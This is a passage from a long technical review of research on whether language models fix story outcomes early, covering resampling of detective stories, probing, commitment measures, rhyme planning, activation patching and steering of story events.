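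Balancing the classes, as Dong and colleagues did with their animals, removes this advantage. If all requests produce a character named Mara at the same rate, no probe can reliably beat chance at predicting her from the prompt state once the classes are balanced, however common she is.

Post-training can still affect a balanced score by changing how strongly the outcome depends on the request. Suppose there are 900 ordinary requests and 100 set in a belfry, and every story has either a fox or an owl. The base model writes about a fox in 60 per cent of the ordinary stories and an owl in 90 per cent of the belfry stories. A probe that detects only the belfry, and so predicts an owl for belfry requests and a fox for all others, is right for 98 per cent of the fox stories but only 20 per cent of the owl stories. Its balanced score is the average of the two, 59 per cent.

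Suppose post-training raises the fox's share to 98 per cent for ordinary requests and leaves the belfry stories unchanged. Most of the remaining owls are then in belfry stories, so the same probe scores 91 per cent on balanced classes. A text-only predictor would do just as well by checking for the word "belfry".

A model can instead respond to different openings in much the same way. In the human endings that Li and colleagues used, the average share of conflict, surprise and curiosity differed by up to 17.8 percentage points between the three collections. In the RLVR model's continuations, it differed by only 3.3. This similarity makes the model's outcomes easier to guess, but leaves fewer differences for a probe to predict.

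### Getting the variety back

Changing the sampling settings has had limited effect. D K and Hatzel varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 in the small OLMo models. In the SFT version, the rate at which the judge matched a story with another by the same model fell from 99 to 77 per cent. The rate hardly changed in the DPO and reinforcement-learning versions. Excluding the least likely tokens, another common setting, had no consistent effect.

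The experiments didn't include temperatures above 1.0, which should produce more variety than the model's own probabilities do. The gain may be small, though. If a model gives "Mara" a probability of 97 per cent and one other name 3 per cent, a temperature of 1.5 lowers Mara's probability only to 91 per cent. Higher temperatures would also make strange words more likely in the rest of the story.

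Asking models to vary their stories helped a little. D K and Hatzel had several models take turns writing stories for the same prompt, showed each model all the earlier stories, and told it to make its own as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but they still resembled other models' stories much more than human ones.

Xu and colleagues had more success by discarding common developments. They built one story piece by piece, generating 100 options for each piece and keeping the one that recurred least in other continuations. The result was more unusual than a story written in one pass, but it took about 2,000 times as many calls to the model. On a stricter measure, it still scored well below a human story from the same prompt.

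Yang's method draws on the base model instead. A set of rules chooses whether the base or the post-trained model generates each token. In Yang's tests, this gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than the alternatives, which suggests that some of the variety that post-training removes can be recovered from the base model without giving up all the benefits of post-training.

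## At what point in a story does its outcome become fixed?

Resampling measures how much of a story can still change at a given point. It shows that in detective stories by some language models, the eventual culprit is often the leading candidate within the first five of 25 paragraphs. The published results don't show that the culprit is nearly certain that early, and in at least one story the choice seems to stay open until the detective names someone.

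### Resampling a detective story

To resample a story, a researcher cuts it at several points, generates $K$ continuations from each cut with the original prompt and sampling settings, and labels each continuation's outcome. Plotting each outcome's share of the continuations against the position of the cut shows where that share reaches the threshold for "fixed", such as 95 per cent.

Suppose a 25-paragraph story ends with the butler's arrest, and resampling gives these results:

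| Cut after | Butler guilty | Share | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraph 3 | 8 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Paragraph 13 | 13 of 20 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Paragraph 22 | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, where $p$ is the share and $K$ is the number of continuations. At the first cut, the true share could easily be anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent. With five continuations, the standard error would be about 0.22, and we would learn little about how likely the butler is to be guilty.

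The rise from 8 to 13 could be luck, since the difference of 0.25 has a standard error of 0.15. The later rise from 13 to 19 is less likely to be luck. But even 19 of 20 doesn't establish that the true share has reached 95 per cent, the threshold for calling the butler's guilt fixed, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 75 per cent to almost 100. Even 20 of 20 wouldn't be enough, since a true share of 86 per cent would produce that result about one time in twenty. To rule out a share below 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a researcher would need 59 continuations, all with a guilty butler.

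Once the true share reaches 95 per cent, the story can still turn around, but the share will later fall to 50 per cent or lower in at most one story in ten. If it fell that far in more than one story in ten, the butler would turn out to be innocent in at least half of those stories. That would be more than 5 per cent of all the stories, so his share could not have been 95 per cent.

### The culprit after three paragraphs

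In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, Wagner, Keydar and Abend apply resampling to detective stories by 13 models from Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether the stories give readers a fair chance to identify the culprit. They had each model write ten stories of 25 paragraphs, one paragraph at a time, with a culprit and a decoy who looks guilty until the end.

They then generated 20 continuations from each of 19 points in a story, using the model that had written it, and OpenAI's o3-mini identified the culprit in each continuation. For GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Gemini-1.5-pro, they could afford only five continuations per point. (Another passage in the paper gives 15 continuations at six points, so the precision of the results is somewhat unclear.)

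To detect what they call early convergence, the researchers counted the stories in which the eventual culprit was guilty in more than half of the continuations from paragraphs 1, 3 and 5. The models differed widely:

- For Gemini-3-flash, this was true of 70 per cent of stories at paragraph 3.
- Gemini-2.5-pro and Gemini-1.5-pro reached 50 per cent at paragraphs 3 to 5.
- Gemini-2.5-flash, with its reasoning switched off, went from none at paragraph 1 to 40 per cent at paragraph 5.
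- Llama-3.1-70B had 30 per cent at both paragraph 1 and paragraph 5.
- GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B had 20 per cent at paragraphs 1 and 3, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

They conclude that most of the models did not converge strongly at the start.

A majority of continuations is a much weaker standard than "nearly all". Suppose that in every Gemini-3-flash story, one suspect is guilty in 70 per cent of the continuations from paragraph 3. The leading suspect will then be guilty in about 70 per cent of the finished stories, which matches the reported result even though no story had a fixed culprit at that point. The result would be the same if the culprit was already certain in seven out of ten stories and undecided in the other three.

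Other figures for Gemini-3-flash suggest that an early favourite can lose the lead. Across all its stories, the eventual culprit was the most common one in the continuations at 64 per cent of paragraphs, including those after the story had revealed the answer. If the culprit had kept the lead from paragraph 3 onwards in seven stories out of ten, those seven alone would account for 64 per cent, and the final paragraphs of the other three would raise the total to about 69 per cent. Sampling error could explain this small shortfall, but the result does not support the idea that early favourites reliably kept the lead.

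Newer models don't consistently settle on a culprit earlier. For Gemini-3.1-pro, the most common culprit in the continuations matched the eventual one at 58 per cent of paragraphs, only 11 percentage points better than guessing at random until the story revealed the culprit. For the older Llama-3.1-70B, the figure was 75 per cent, 34 points better than guessing this way. In one story by Gemini-2.5-flash, resampling gave no useful indication of the culprit before the revelation, so the model could apparently have chosen a different culprit until very late.

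The set-up makes it hard to say how the same models would behave in ordinary use. The prompt printed in the paper's appendix gives the model the culprit's identity before each paragraph. If the researchers had used that prompt for the new continuations, nearly all the continuations should have had the same culprit from the start. They didn't, so the researchers probably used a different prompt for at least part of the work, but the paper doesn't explain this.

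The researchers also discarded each model's written reasoning after every paragraph. A model that had decided before paragraph 4 that the gardener was guilty would have had to work out the culprit again before paragraph 5, using only the story so far. When someone asks a reasoning model for a complete story, though, any culprit chosen in the reasoning stays available throughout. To resample such a story fairly, a researcher would have to keep the reasoning at every cut, and might then find that the culprit was fixed before the first sentence.

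### What readers could tell

Twenty people read 54 of the generated stories and picked one of four suspects after every paragraph. The researchers also had o3-mini guess the culprit while taking events at face value and ignoring the possibility of a trick. The table gives the percentage of paragraphs after which each method picked the right culprit, calculated from the study's published scores. The percentages include paragraphs after the revelation.

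| Writing model | Stories | Most common culprit in continuations | Human readers | Face-value reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-flash with reasoning | 5 | 77% | 38% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6 | 67% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 5 | 66% | 68% | 43% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 5 | 63% | 39% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 47% | 47% | 43% |
| All ten models with human readers | 54 | 57% | 46% | 33% |

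In Gemini-2.5-pro's stories, the culprit was often the writing model's most likely choice well before people could identify them. The face-value reader did even worse than people because the decoy misled it. In Llama-3.3-70B's stories, people identified the culprit as well as resampling did.

In theory, no forecast made from the text can beat perfect resampling on average, because resampling gives the true distribution of outcomes. Human readers' two-point lead over resampling on Gemini-1.5-pro's stories is within the sampling error for five stories and five continuations from each point in the text. Gemini-1.5-pro also gave the culprit the same name in 90 per cent of its stories, and such repetition often makes an outcome likely from the prompt alone.

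The gap between resampling and human readers could come from subtle clues that people missed, from the writing model's habits, or from rules the readers didn't know, such as the rule that the obvious suspect must be innocent. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave the stories to Gemini-3-flash, told it how they had been written, and asked it to predict the culprit. They report that it came close to the resampling score even before it was shown any other stories by the writing model, and they attribute this to what it had been told about the set-up.

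The published figures for this test are inconsistent, however. For Gemini-2.5-pro's stories, the informed reader was right at 58 per cent of paragraphs in the five stories that people had read, but at 34 per cent across all ten. That implies it was right at only about 9 per cent of paragraphs in the other five, which is less than the share of the story that comes after the revelation. The explanation may well be correct, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

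The researchers use Charles Dickens to show the difference between an author's plan and the odds of each ending. Dickens died before he finished *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, and other writers have since written many different endings. He may have had one in mind, but we couldn't work out which from any number of plausible continuations. A language model has no separate plan, so if resampling gives three possible murderers, the choice between them is still open.

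### Forecasts by another model

In the same study, the researchers used Gemini-1.5-flash to continue the Sherlock Holmes and Hercule Poirot stories because they couldn't resample Arthur Conan Doyle or Agatha Christie. The shares therefore describe what Gemini would write next, not whether Christie had settled on the murderer.

The same limit applies to *Spoiler Alert*, in which Sui and colleagues had Qwen3-32B predict endings to stories that people and other models had written. The results show how well an outside reader can forecast an ending. Qwen's forecast can be wrong even when the ending is already fixed, if the writing model has a tendency that the forecast doesn't account for. The forecast can also be confident too early. For example, Qwen might give a high probability that the butler did it while the writing model still has a 60 per cent chance of making the niece the culprit, because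 that model often clears the obvious suspect in the last scene.

With that caveat, the models' stories were easier to guess than the *New Yorker* stories, mostly at the end. The overall and late figures imply that about 74 per cent of guesses were wrong in the first four-fifths of the models' stories, compared with about 81 per cent for the magazine. In the last fifth, 22 per cent of guesses were wrong for the models and 61 per cent for the magazine. Stories from two collections of amateur writing fell in between, with 31 and 38 per cent of late guesses wrong.

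Even the small early gap may be partly an artefact. The judging model compared each guess with at most 2,000 words of the remaining story. The magazine's stories average about 3,400 words, so for guesses made near the beginning of many of them, those 2,000 words left out the real ending, and the judge could have marked a correct guess as wrong. The models' stories average about 1,400 words and mostly fit within the limit. The late comparison doesn't have this problem, because no story exceeded 5,000 words and the text left by that point was short enough to include the ending. When Sui and colleagues group stories of similar length, the models' endings are still easier to guess late in the story than the magazine's in every group.

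Model stories also resolve their questions faster. Sui and colleagues compared local peaks in the share of wrong guesses with the lowest share at the next ten positions. That low averaged 52 per cent of the peak in the magazine's stories and 23 per cent in the models' stories.

In a romance by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a famous actor hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop. The ending is hard to guess until about 64 per cent of the way through, when the unimpressed owner invites him into the back room for tea. The share of wrong guesses then drops to 29 per cent and has levelled off by the final sentences. John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village" has a similar situation, in which a married man walks a guest home, but 45 per cent of guesses are still wrong 91 per cent of the way through that story.

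Some of the guesses counted as correct may not match the specifics of the story's ending. The main text describes the judging as strict, but the instructions to the judging model are lenient. The model is supposed to accept a guess with similar characters, similar types of events or "a matching emotional arc", and to reject it only if the outcome is fundamentally different. For the bookshop story, a guess that the pair kiss and a guess that they quietly drink tea might both pass.

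In the human check, three people judged 600 guesses under stricter instructions, which required the same event to occur. The two people assigned to each guess agreed on 423 of them. The judge had accepted 205 of these and rejected 218. The people rejected 88 of the guesses it had accepted and accepted 46 of those it had rejected. If those error rates held throughout, the 78 per cent success rate in the last fifth of the models' stories would fall to about 50 per cent.

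That correction is rough because the guesses came from every stage of six model-written stories. The judge agreed with people least in the last third of a story, where its verdicts matter most here, and nobody tested it on the magazine's stories. The results are good evidence that the general direction of a model's ending becomes obvious late in the story, but we can't tell from them how often the particular event is settled by then.

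### Preferring an answer before giving it

Resampling takes a lot of compute, but another method takes less when there are only a few possible outcomes. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured, without generating continuations, how soon a model's preference between two answers becomes stable. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple arithmetic questions, such as whether four numbers add up to an even number, and told it to write several lines before giving its answer.

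At every token before the verdict, they calculated how likely the model would be to write each answer at once:

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x_{\le t}) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x_{\le t})$$

Here $x_{\le t}$ is the prompt and the response so far, and $P(\text{yes})$ is the total probability of a fixed set of phrases that mean yes. Both $P(\text{yes})$ and $P(\text{no})$ can be tiny in the middle of a response. If they are 0.0008 and 0.0001, yes is eight times as likely as no, so $\delta_t$ is 2.08 and yes has 89 per cent of their combined probability.

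Zhang and colleagues then define three quantities. The onset is the first token at which a program can read an answer in the text. The commitment time is the earliest point before the onset at which the eventual answer is ahead by at least 2 on this scale (88 per cent) and after which it stays ahead. The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the onset.

In the three versions of the odd-or-even task, the average lead was 17 to 20 tokens, and the model gave its answer after 41 to 54 tokens. In a task that asked which of two sums was larger, the lead was 31 tokens out of 37. The model got 16 per cent of those comparisons wrong, and the measure followed its eventual answer instead of the correct one. In eight wrong responses, the preference for the wrong answer had stabilized an average of 19 tokens before the model gave it.

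The preference may already be visible to a reader even when the lead is positive. If the model has written that the total is 24, anyone can see that the answer will be "even", although the program won't find an answer until the verdict line. Zhang and colleagues also used greedy decoding. Resampling with it would make every answer look fixed from the start, but their measure avoids this by using the model's probabilities.

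The commitment time can only be found once the response is complete, because it depends on the final answer and on the preference never switching afterwards. Even a strong preference halfway through the response might not last. Resampling doesn't have this limitation, because the continuations include any later switches.

To apply the measure to a story, a researcher would need a short list of possible outcomes, such as which of four suspects is guilty or whether a trapped miner lives. Each outcome would need a set of phrases comparable to those for the other outcomes, because a long phrase usually has a lower probability than a short one. The researcher would also need a reliable way to find the first sentence that reveals the outcome, which is harder in a story than in a text that states it on a line beginning "Verdict".

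A more basic difficulty is that the calculation measures which answer the model would write immediately. Halfway through a mystery, the model might well accuse the decoy, because the clues point to him, but it might convict the niece if it went on to finish the story. A preference for "It was the butler" at paragraph 13 could therefore be strong and stable for several pages and still fail to predict the ending. The researcher would have to compare the measure with resampled endings before trusting it.

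Zhang and colleagues also trained a linear predictor to estimate $\delta_t$ from the hidden state. Within each version of the odd-or-even task, its estimates had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the actual values. The estimates got worse when the researchers trained the predictor on some versions and tested it on another, especially when the wording of the prompt changed. So the odds of an immediate answer can be decoded, but a predictor trained on one kind of request may not work on another. For a story, the predictor would estimate each ending's share of the resampled continuations.

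### A single word or a gradual drift?

In the butler example, the share rises from 65 per cent after paragraph 13 to 95 per cent after paragraph 22. A single word might have caused the whole change, such as "his" in a sentence about whose glove was in the pantry, or a dozen small details might each have added a little. We can't tell which from cuts this far apart.

Bigelow and colleagues' method is designed to find such forks by resampling at every token and also trying the likely alternatives. Using it on a long story would take a great deal of computation. In the detective-story study, only 19 cuts required about 13 million tokens of input per story for the writing model alone, because the model has to write each continuation paragraph by paragraph with all the earlier text as input.

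If the change happens in one jump, a researcher can find it with far fewer cuts. In nine paragraphs totalling 900 words, resampling from the middle shows which half contains the jump, and repeating this about ten times on the remaining half narrows it to one word. Each step needs enough continuations to tell 65 per cent from 95 per cent, and the search can go wrong if the share rises and falls several times.

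Resampling could also help to interpret a change in a probe's accuracy. Dong and colleagues' probes became less accurate in the middle of a sentence. The choice of animal may have become less certain there, or the probes may have worked less well at those positions. Resampling from the same positions would show how likely each animal was. If an owl appeared in 95 per cent of continuations throughout the sentence, the drop in accuracy would be due to the probe.

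A fork also shows that the outcome was still open just before it. If the model gave "his" a probability of only 60 per cent, the ending depended heavily on one random draw more than halfway through the story.

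## Does changing the internal state change the story?

Changing a language model's hidden states can change the word that ends a line of verse and the mix of events in a long story. But when Hanna and Ameisen tried to swap the animal in Dong and colleagues' task, the animal mostly stayed the same. There is good evidence that an upcoming word can shape the text before it, but only over a few words.

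### Trying to move the fox

Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning a word only if its representation of that word causes it to write the word later (forward planning) and also shapes the text leading up to the word (backward planning). Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". After reading "Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin", which would show forward planning. For backward planning, the representation would also have to cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

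Suppose that, in the mining station story, replacing the representation of a fox with one of an owl puts an owl in the story but doesn't change the scratching in the vents. The model has then met only the first condition.

Hanna and Ameisen first repeated Dong and colleagues' probing experiment using only hidden states from the end of the prompt. The original study had also included states from partway through the response, which left doubt about whether the prompt state alone was enough. For Llama-3-8B, which was also in the original study, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. They scored about 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models. A probe can therefore decode the animal from the prompt state alone in some models, although this experiment also lacked a text-only predictor.

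They then paired each request with a randomly chosen request that had led to a different animal, and copied the second request's prompt state into the first request's run at every layer. Suppose the first request normally leads to "As they worked, a curious fox" and the second to "High above them, an owl". After the replacement, the response has to begin with "High", because the model computes the first token from the prompt state. If the prompt state also determined the animal, an owl should follow.

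Changing the internal state rarely changed the story. In every model tested, the animal from the second request appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and the original animal stayed the same in more than 70 per cent. The information the probes read at the end of the prompt had little influence on the animal. A simple explanation is that the model works out the animal when it needs one, using the first sentence of the story, which is still in the text.

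The result doesn't rule out that the model had settled on the animal, because it could have used hidden states elsewhere in the prompt. The words "a new animal character" come before the last token, and the swap didn't change the hidden states there. The test was also demanding because the two stories were unrelated. An owl from a forest story may not suit one about a fishing trip. Pairs of first sentences that differ in a single word would make a fairer test.

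Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the second condition holds here either, because the words before the animal are usually generic.

### "An" before "accountant"

The clearest evidence for both conditions comes from a much shorter task, in which the planned word is only two tokens away. Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". They generated the descriptions with Claude, then filtered them and rewrote some by hand. The Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Larger models did better on "an", but of the five models up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest chose it in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

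The researchers examined the models with transcoders, separate networks trained to break part of a model's computation into many features, most of them inactive on any given text. One feature might be active on text about accounting. When a model wrongly chose "a", multiplying the features for the planned word by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying randomly chosen features had no such effect.

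The features for "accountant" might have promoted "an" directly, because the model happens to represent the two words similarly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the same features while holding all the others constant. Most of the effect disappeared, so it must depend mostly on intermediate features, such as those that specifically promote "an".

Small models can work out a coming word and still choose the wrong word before it. Asked how many animals are left after four out of five dogs leave, they write the right number after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". The 8-billion-parameter model always got this verb right but still had trouble with "an". In Spanish, no model chose the feminine article "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that needed it, and the researchers found few planning features. Models seem to learn to plan separately for each kind of construction, so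 success with articles is little evidence that they plan characters or plot outcomes.

### What rhymes have shown

Rhyming verse tests planning over a whole line. The recent work began with an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic, its developer, published in 2025. According to *What's the plan?*, the researchers gave the model a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line. When they suppressed these features, the model was more likely to write "His hunger was a powerful habit".

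When the rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "habit", the words before it changed to fit, from "like a starving" to "a powerful". The researchers could even make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. But the evidence was a few persuasive examples from one model, and outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment because the model was proprietary.

*What's the plan?* tests the idea on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method. To turn a rhyme in "-ing" into one in "-ight", the researchers averaged the hidden states at the end of 85 lines of each kind and took the difference:

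$$v = 1.5\,\big(\bar{h}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

They added $v$ to the hidden state at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", the model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with $v$ added it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, adding $v$ produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced a correct one.

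To test backward planning, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Given only "Soaring above bathed in a golden", a model may well write "light", although it no longer has a first line to rhyme with. All 23 models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and they did about as well on steered lines as on ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the rhyme influences the words before it, because the steered lines followed the same first lines but led to different rhymes.

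Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets in Qwen-3, a model family that both studies tested. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, whereas the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymes about 60 per cent of the time. The earlier words of the second line changed too, but they didn't suit the new rhyme any better. With steering still on, the model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original line's earlier words as after those it had written under steering.

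The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. A line passes the missing-word test if its last few words suggest the rhyme, even if the rest of the line would suit any ending. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two lines, which could have hidden a small advantage for the new line. Their method also missed some of the features involved in rhyming.

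Both studies suggest that the rhyme has its main effect late in the line. Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active near the end of the second line and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first, where it picks up the rhyme. *What's the plan?* traces most of the effect of steering in four Gemma2 9B examples to two attention heads, small units that move information between positions. These heads usually matter only towards the end of the line. In one example, a house has stood for years "enduring", and steering changes the next words from "every trick" to "sun and rain". The rhyme affects the choice of "sun", but the house and its years of standing stay the same.

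### Where the model keeps the rhyme

In many of the models in *What's the plan?*, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. Changing the hidden state there is close to changing the word itself. We'd expect replacing "wing" with "height" in the prompt to change the rhyme even if the model did no planning at the end of the line. Steering at the line break is more informative about planning because the model has already read the rhyme word by then, but it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

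Ma and Rui found the same contrast in a patching experiment on 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. When they patched every layer at the line break, 67 per cent of second lines switched to the other rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but no more than 7 per cent did in any other model. Patching the rhyme word switched the rhyme in most models, with success rates of 75 to 85 per cent in the largest model of each family.

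In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme word is the effective place to intervene. Around layer 30 of 62, its influence drops and the line break's rises. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching only this route changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of lines, nearly as many as replacing the whole hidden state at the best single layer (63 per cent). As a control, they replaced the hidden state at the rhyme word with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and the other rhyme almost never appeared.

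These results also limit what we can conclude from the animal swap. In 13 of the 14 models, a researcher who patched only the line break could have concluded that the model wasn't using the rhyme, when it was using rhyme information from one word earlier. In the animal swap, Hanna and Ameisen patched only the last token of the prompt. Repeating the swap at each earlier position would show whether the model was using information about the animal from those positions.

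Size alone doesn't explain the handover, since Llama-3.1-70B doesn't show it and the smaller Gemma-3-27B does. The patching experiment tests only forward planning. In the examples Ma and Rui print, the prompt already includes the first few words of the second line, and they measure the rhyme without checking whether the preceding words fit it.

### Why a plot is harder to test than a couplet

In a couplet, the researcher knows in advance where the important word will be and can check its rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the word comes about eight tokens after the line break. They could also write pairs of first lines that differ in a single word, such as "filled with silent doom" and "filled with silent dread". The meaning hardly changes but the rhyme does, so a successful patch is easy to interpret. After one patch, the model continued the "doom" line with someone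 hearing "a creaking bed", which rhymes with "dread".

The murderer can be named anywhere in a story, so someone has to read each story to label the outcome. The outcome may also vary between samples from the same request, so the researcher has to show a change in the distribution of outcomes rather than a change in a single ending.

The first line of a couplet also determines which sound the model needs, so changing the rhyme sound shows that the model uses a constraint it has already read. Choosing between "rabbit" and "habit" is more like choosing a fox for a story, because the first line allows either word. A request for a story about an animal allows even more options.

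Researchers could still adapt the design of the rhyme experiments to story endings. Suppose a trapped miner survives in 90 per cent of stories when the request gives him a working radio and in 30 per cent when the radio is broken. A researcher could copy the prompt state from the first request into the second and sample many stories. If survival rose from 30 per cent towards 90, the prompt state would be affecting the outcome. To test backward planning, the researcher could cut each story before the rescue or death, remove the request, and have the unmodified model continue it. If the miner then survived more often than in stories written without the copied state, the text before the cut must already have made his survival more likely.

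Hanna and Ameisen also steered models in ordinary prose, which is closer to story generation than their couplets were. In some couplets, they had found features that promoted a specific word, such as "night" or "dream", before the model wrote it. They amplified these features while models continued short fragments from TinyStories. One continuation changed from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". A "recurring dream" appeared in other stories.

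A case counted as a full success if the target word appeared, the text stayed coherent up to that point, and the words before the target had changed to fit it. Larger models were better at producing the word and adapting the text, but their text was no more coherent. Even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three conditions in only 10 per cent of cases. Claude first judged coherence, and the researchers then checked samples by hand because Claude sometimes missed incoherent text and was unreliable at judging whether the earlier words had adapted.

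The adaptation covered only the words "in the", which lead up to "night"; the girl and the cat were already in the story. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in their largest model. Since the ability grew with size, much larger models may plan further ahead, but going from two words to a plot is a large extrapolation.

### Steering stories towards social events

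Jung and colleagues steered whole stories. They used their probe for SOCIAL events, such as a new alliance or a quarrel, to push OLMo towards or away from that type of event. Because the probe computes a weighted sum, changing the hidden state in line with the weights raises the probe's score. They turned the weights into a direction and added it to the hidden state:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + k\,s\,v, \qquad v = \frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert}$$

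Here $w$ contains the probe's weights and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each number in the hidden state. The researchers divided $w$ by $\sigma$ because they had rescaled the hidden states before training the probe. The direction $v$ has length 1, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the training stories' hidden states along $v$, measured at the end of each story's first event. The strength $k$ is therefore the size of the push as a multiple of $s$. To push away from SOCIAL events, they subtracted the same amount.

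They applied the push at layer 27 of 64, from the last token of the prompt onward. The request was again "Write a long story". At each of six strengths, OLMo wrote 100 stories without steering, 100 pushed towards SOCIAL events, 100 pushed away from them, and 100 pushed in a random direction at right angles to $v$. The four conditions used the same 100 random seeds. The model that labelled the events wasn't told which condition a story came from.

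The table gives the average share of a story's events that were SOCIAL at the two highest strengths:

| Strength | No steering | Towards SOCIAL | Away from SOCIAL | Random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 39.5% | 56.6% | 15.1% | 32.9% |
| 32 | 41.0% | 67.1% | 8.3% | 33.2% |

At strength 16, steering toward SOCIAL events raised the share by 17.1 percentage points (95 per cent interval 12.5 to 21.9), and steering away from them lowered it by 24.4 points (19.8 to 28.9). At strength 32, the share rose by 26.1 points or fell by 32.7. At strength 8, only steering away from SOCIAL events had a statistically significant effect compared with no steering, and at lower strengths neither direction did.

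At strength 32, the push towards SOCIAL events raised their share more by removing other kinds of event than by adding social ones. The average number of SOCIAL events per story rose from 3.7 to 4.8, while the number of events without a SOCIAL label fell from about 5.5 to 1.8.

The push also changed the shares of the other two labels. One event can have several labels, so a change in one share doesn't force a change in the others. At strength 16, pushing towards SOCIAL events lowered the share of INTERNAL events by 7.0 points and WORLD-STATE events by 9.8, while pushing away raised the share of INTERNAL events by 11.6. At strength 32, the labelling model marked eight of the 100 stories pushed towards SOCIAL events as disruptively repetitive and five as incoherent or otherwise broken, and found no events in seven. These groups may overlap. Jung and colleagues kept all the stories in the analysis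 and counted those without events as having a SOCIAL share of zero.

The random direction also lowered the SOCIAL share, by 6.6 points at strength 16 and 7.8 at strength 32. Part of the drop from pushing away may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. Compared with the random direction at strength 16, pushing toward SOCIAL raised the share by 23.7 points and pushing away lowered it by 17.8, so the probe's direction still mattered in both cases. But the researchers tried only one random direction, and another might have had a different effect.

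The main experiment used OLMo, chosen after a pilot with 30 stories per condition in which steering worked on OLMo but not on Gemma. Its 100 seeds included the 30 from the pilot, so it isn't an independent replication.

Steering failed in Gemma even though its probe had predicted the next SOCIAL event about as well as OLMo's, which shows that a direction can predict an event well and still be useless for controlling it. Strengths of up to 4 had no clear effect. At strength 8, pushing in either direction reduced the share of SOCIAL events, and the labelling model marked 22 of 30 stories as broken in one direction and 29 of 30 in the other. At strengths 16 and 32, every steered story was broken and contained no events. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a different layer or method might have worked.

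### Why a push at every token proves less than it seems to

The OLMo experiment shows that adding this direction changes the story, but it doesn't show that OLMo uses the direction without this intervention. Jung and colleagues themselves say their results don't establish that the hidden state at the end of one event determines the next event.

At strengths 1 and 2, which are within the ordinary variation between stories, the effects were too small to distinguish from zero, although the intervals allow for an effect of several points. Clear effects in both directions required a push of 16 standard deviations, far beyond what the model would normally produce, at least at the end of a first event. Still, if the model normally relied heavily on this direction to select the next event, we might expect a smaller push to make a visible difference.

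Another problem is that the researchers changed the hidden state at every token, or about 1,200 times in an average OLMo story. Suppose the direction only makes words like "sister", "captain" and "promised" slightly more likely as the next token. After a few paragraphs, the story would have more people in it and more promises for them to break. The model would then continue from this text and produce more social events. The steering would work even though no hidden state ever contained a plan for a quarrel.

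OLMo might also normally get its information about the next event from somewhere other than the hidden state at the end of the paragraph. In the story about Ines, the captain's accusation is in the text, and the model can use attention to retrieve it from there. The hidden state could contain a copy that a probe can read but the model mostly doesn't use, as happens with the rhyme at the line break in Qwen and Llama. A large change to that copy could still affect the output.

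A more precise experiment would intervene once, at the end of a single event. The researcher could replace the hidden state after the captain cancels Ines's contract with one from a story in which a storm came next, then generate many continuations without further intervention. If storms and other WORLD-STATE events became much more common as the next event, the hidden state at that point would be affecting what happens next. Removing the SOCIAL direction there, instead of adding to it, would test whether the model needs it.

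A successful patch can leave doubt about whether the model normally uses the patched information. Ma and Rui raise this question about the rhyme information at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, which may have an effect only when a researcher inserts it. They suggest further interventions on the five attention heads to find out.

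## Do models contradict or revise what they have already written?

Language models do contradict what they have already written. In one large test, the best model made about one detectable error for every eleven 9,000-word stories, and weaker models made far more per word. Models also seldom revise, even when they can. Neither finding is much evidence for or against early fixation, because a model can get a character's eye colour wrong in a story whose ending was fixed from the start.

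### Contradiction, revision and change of course

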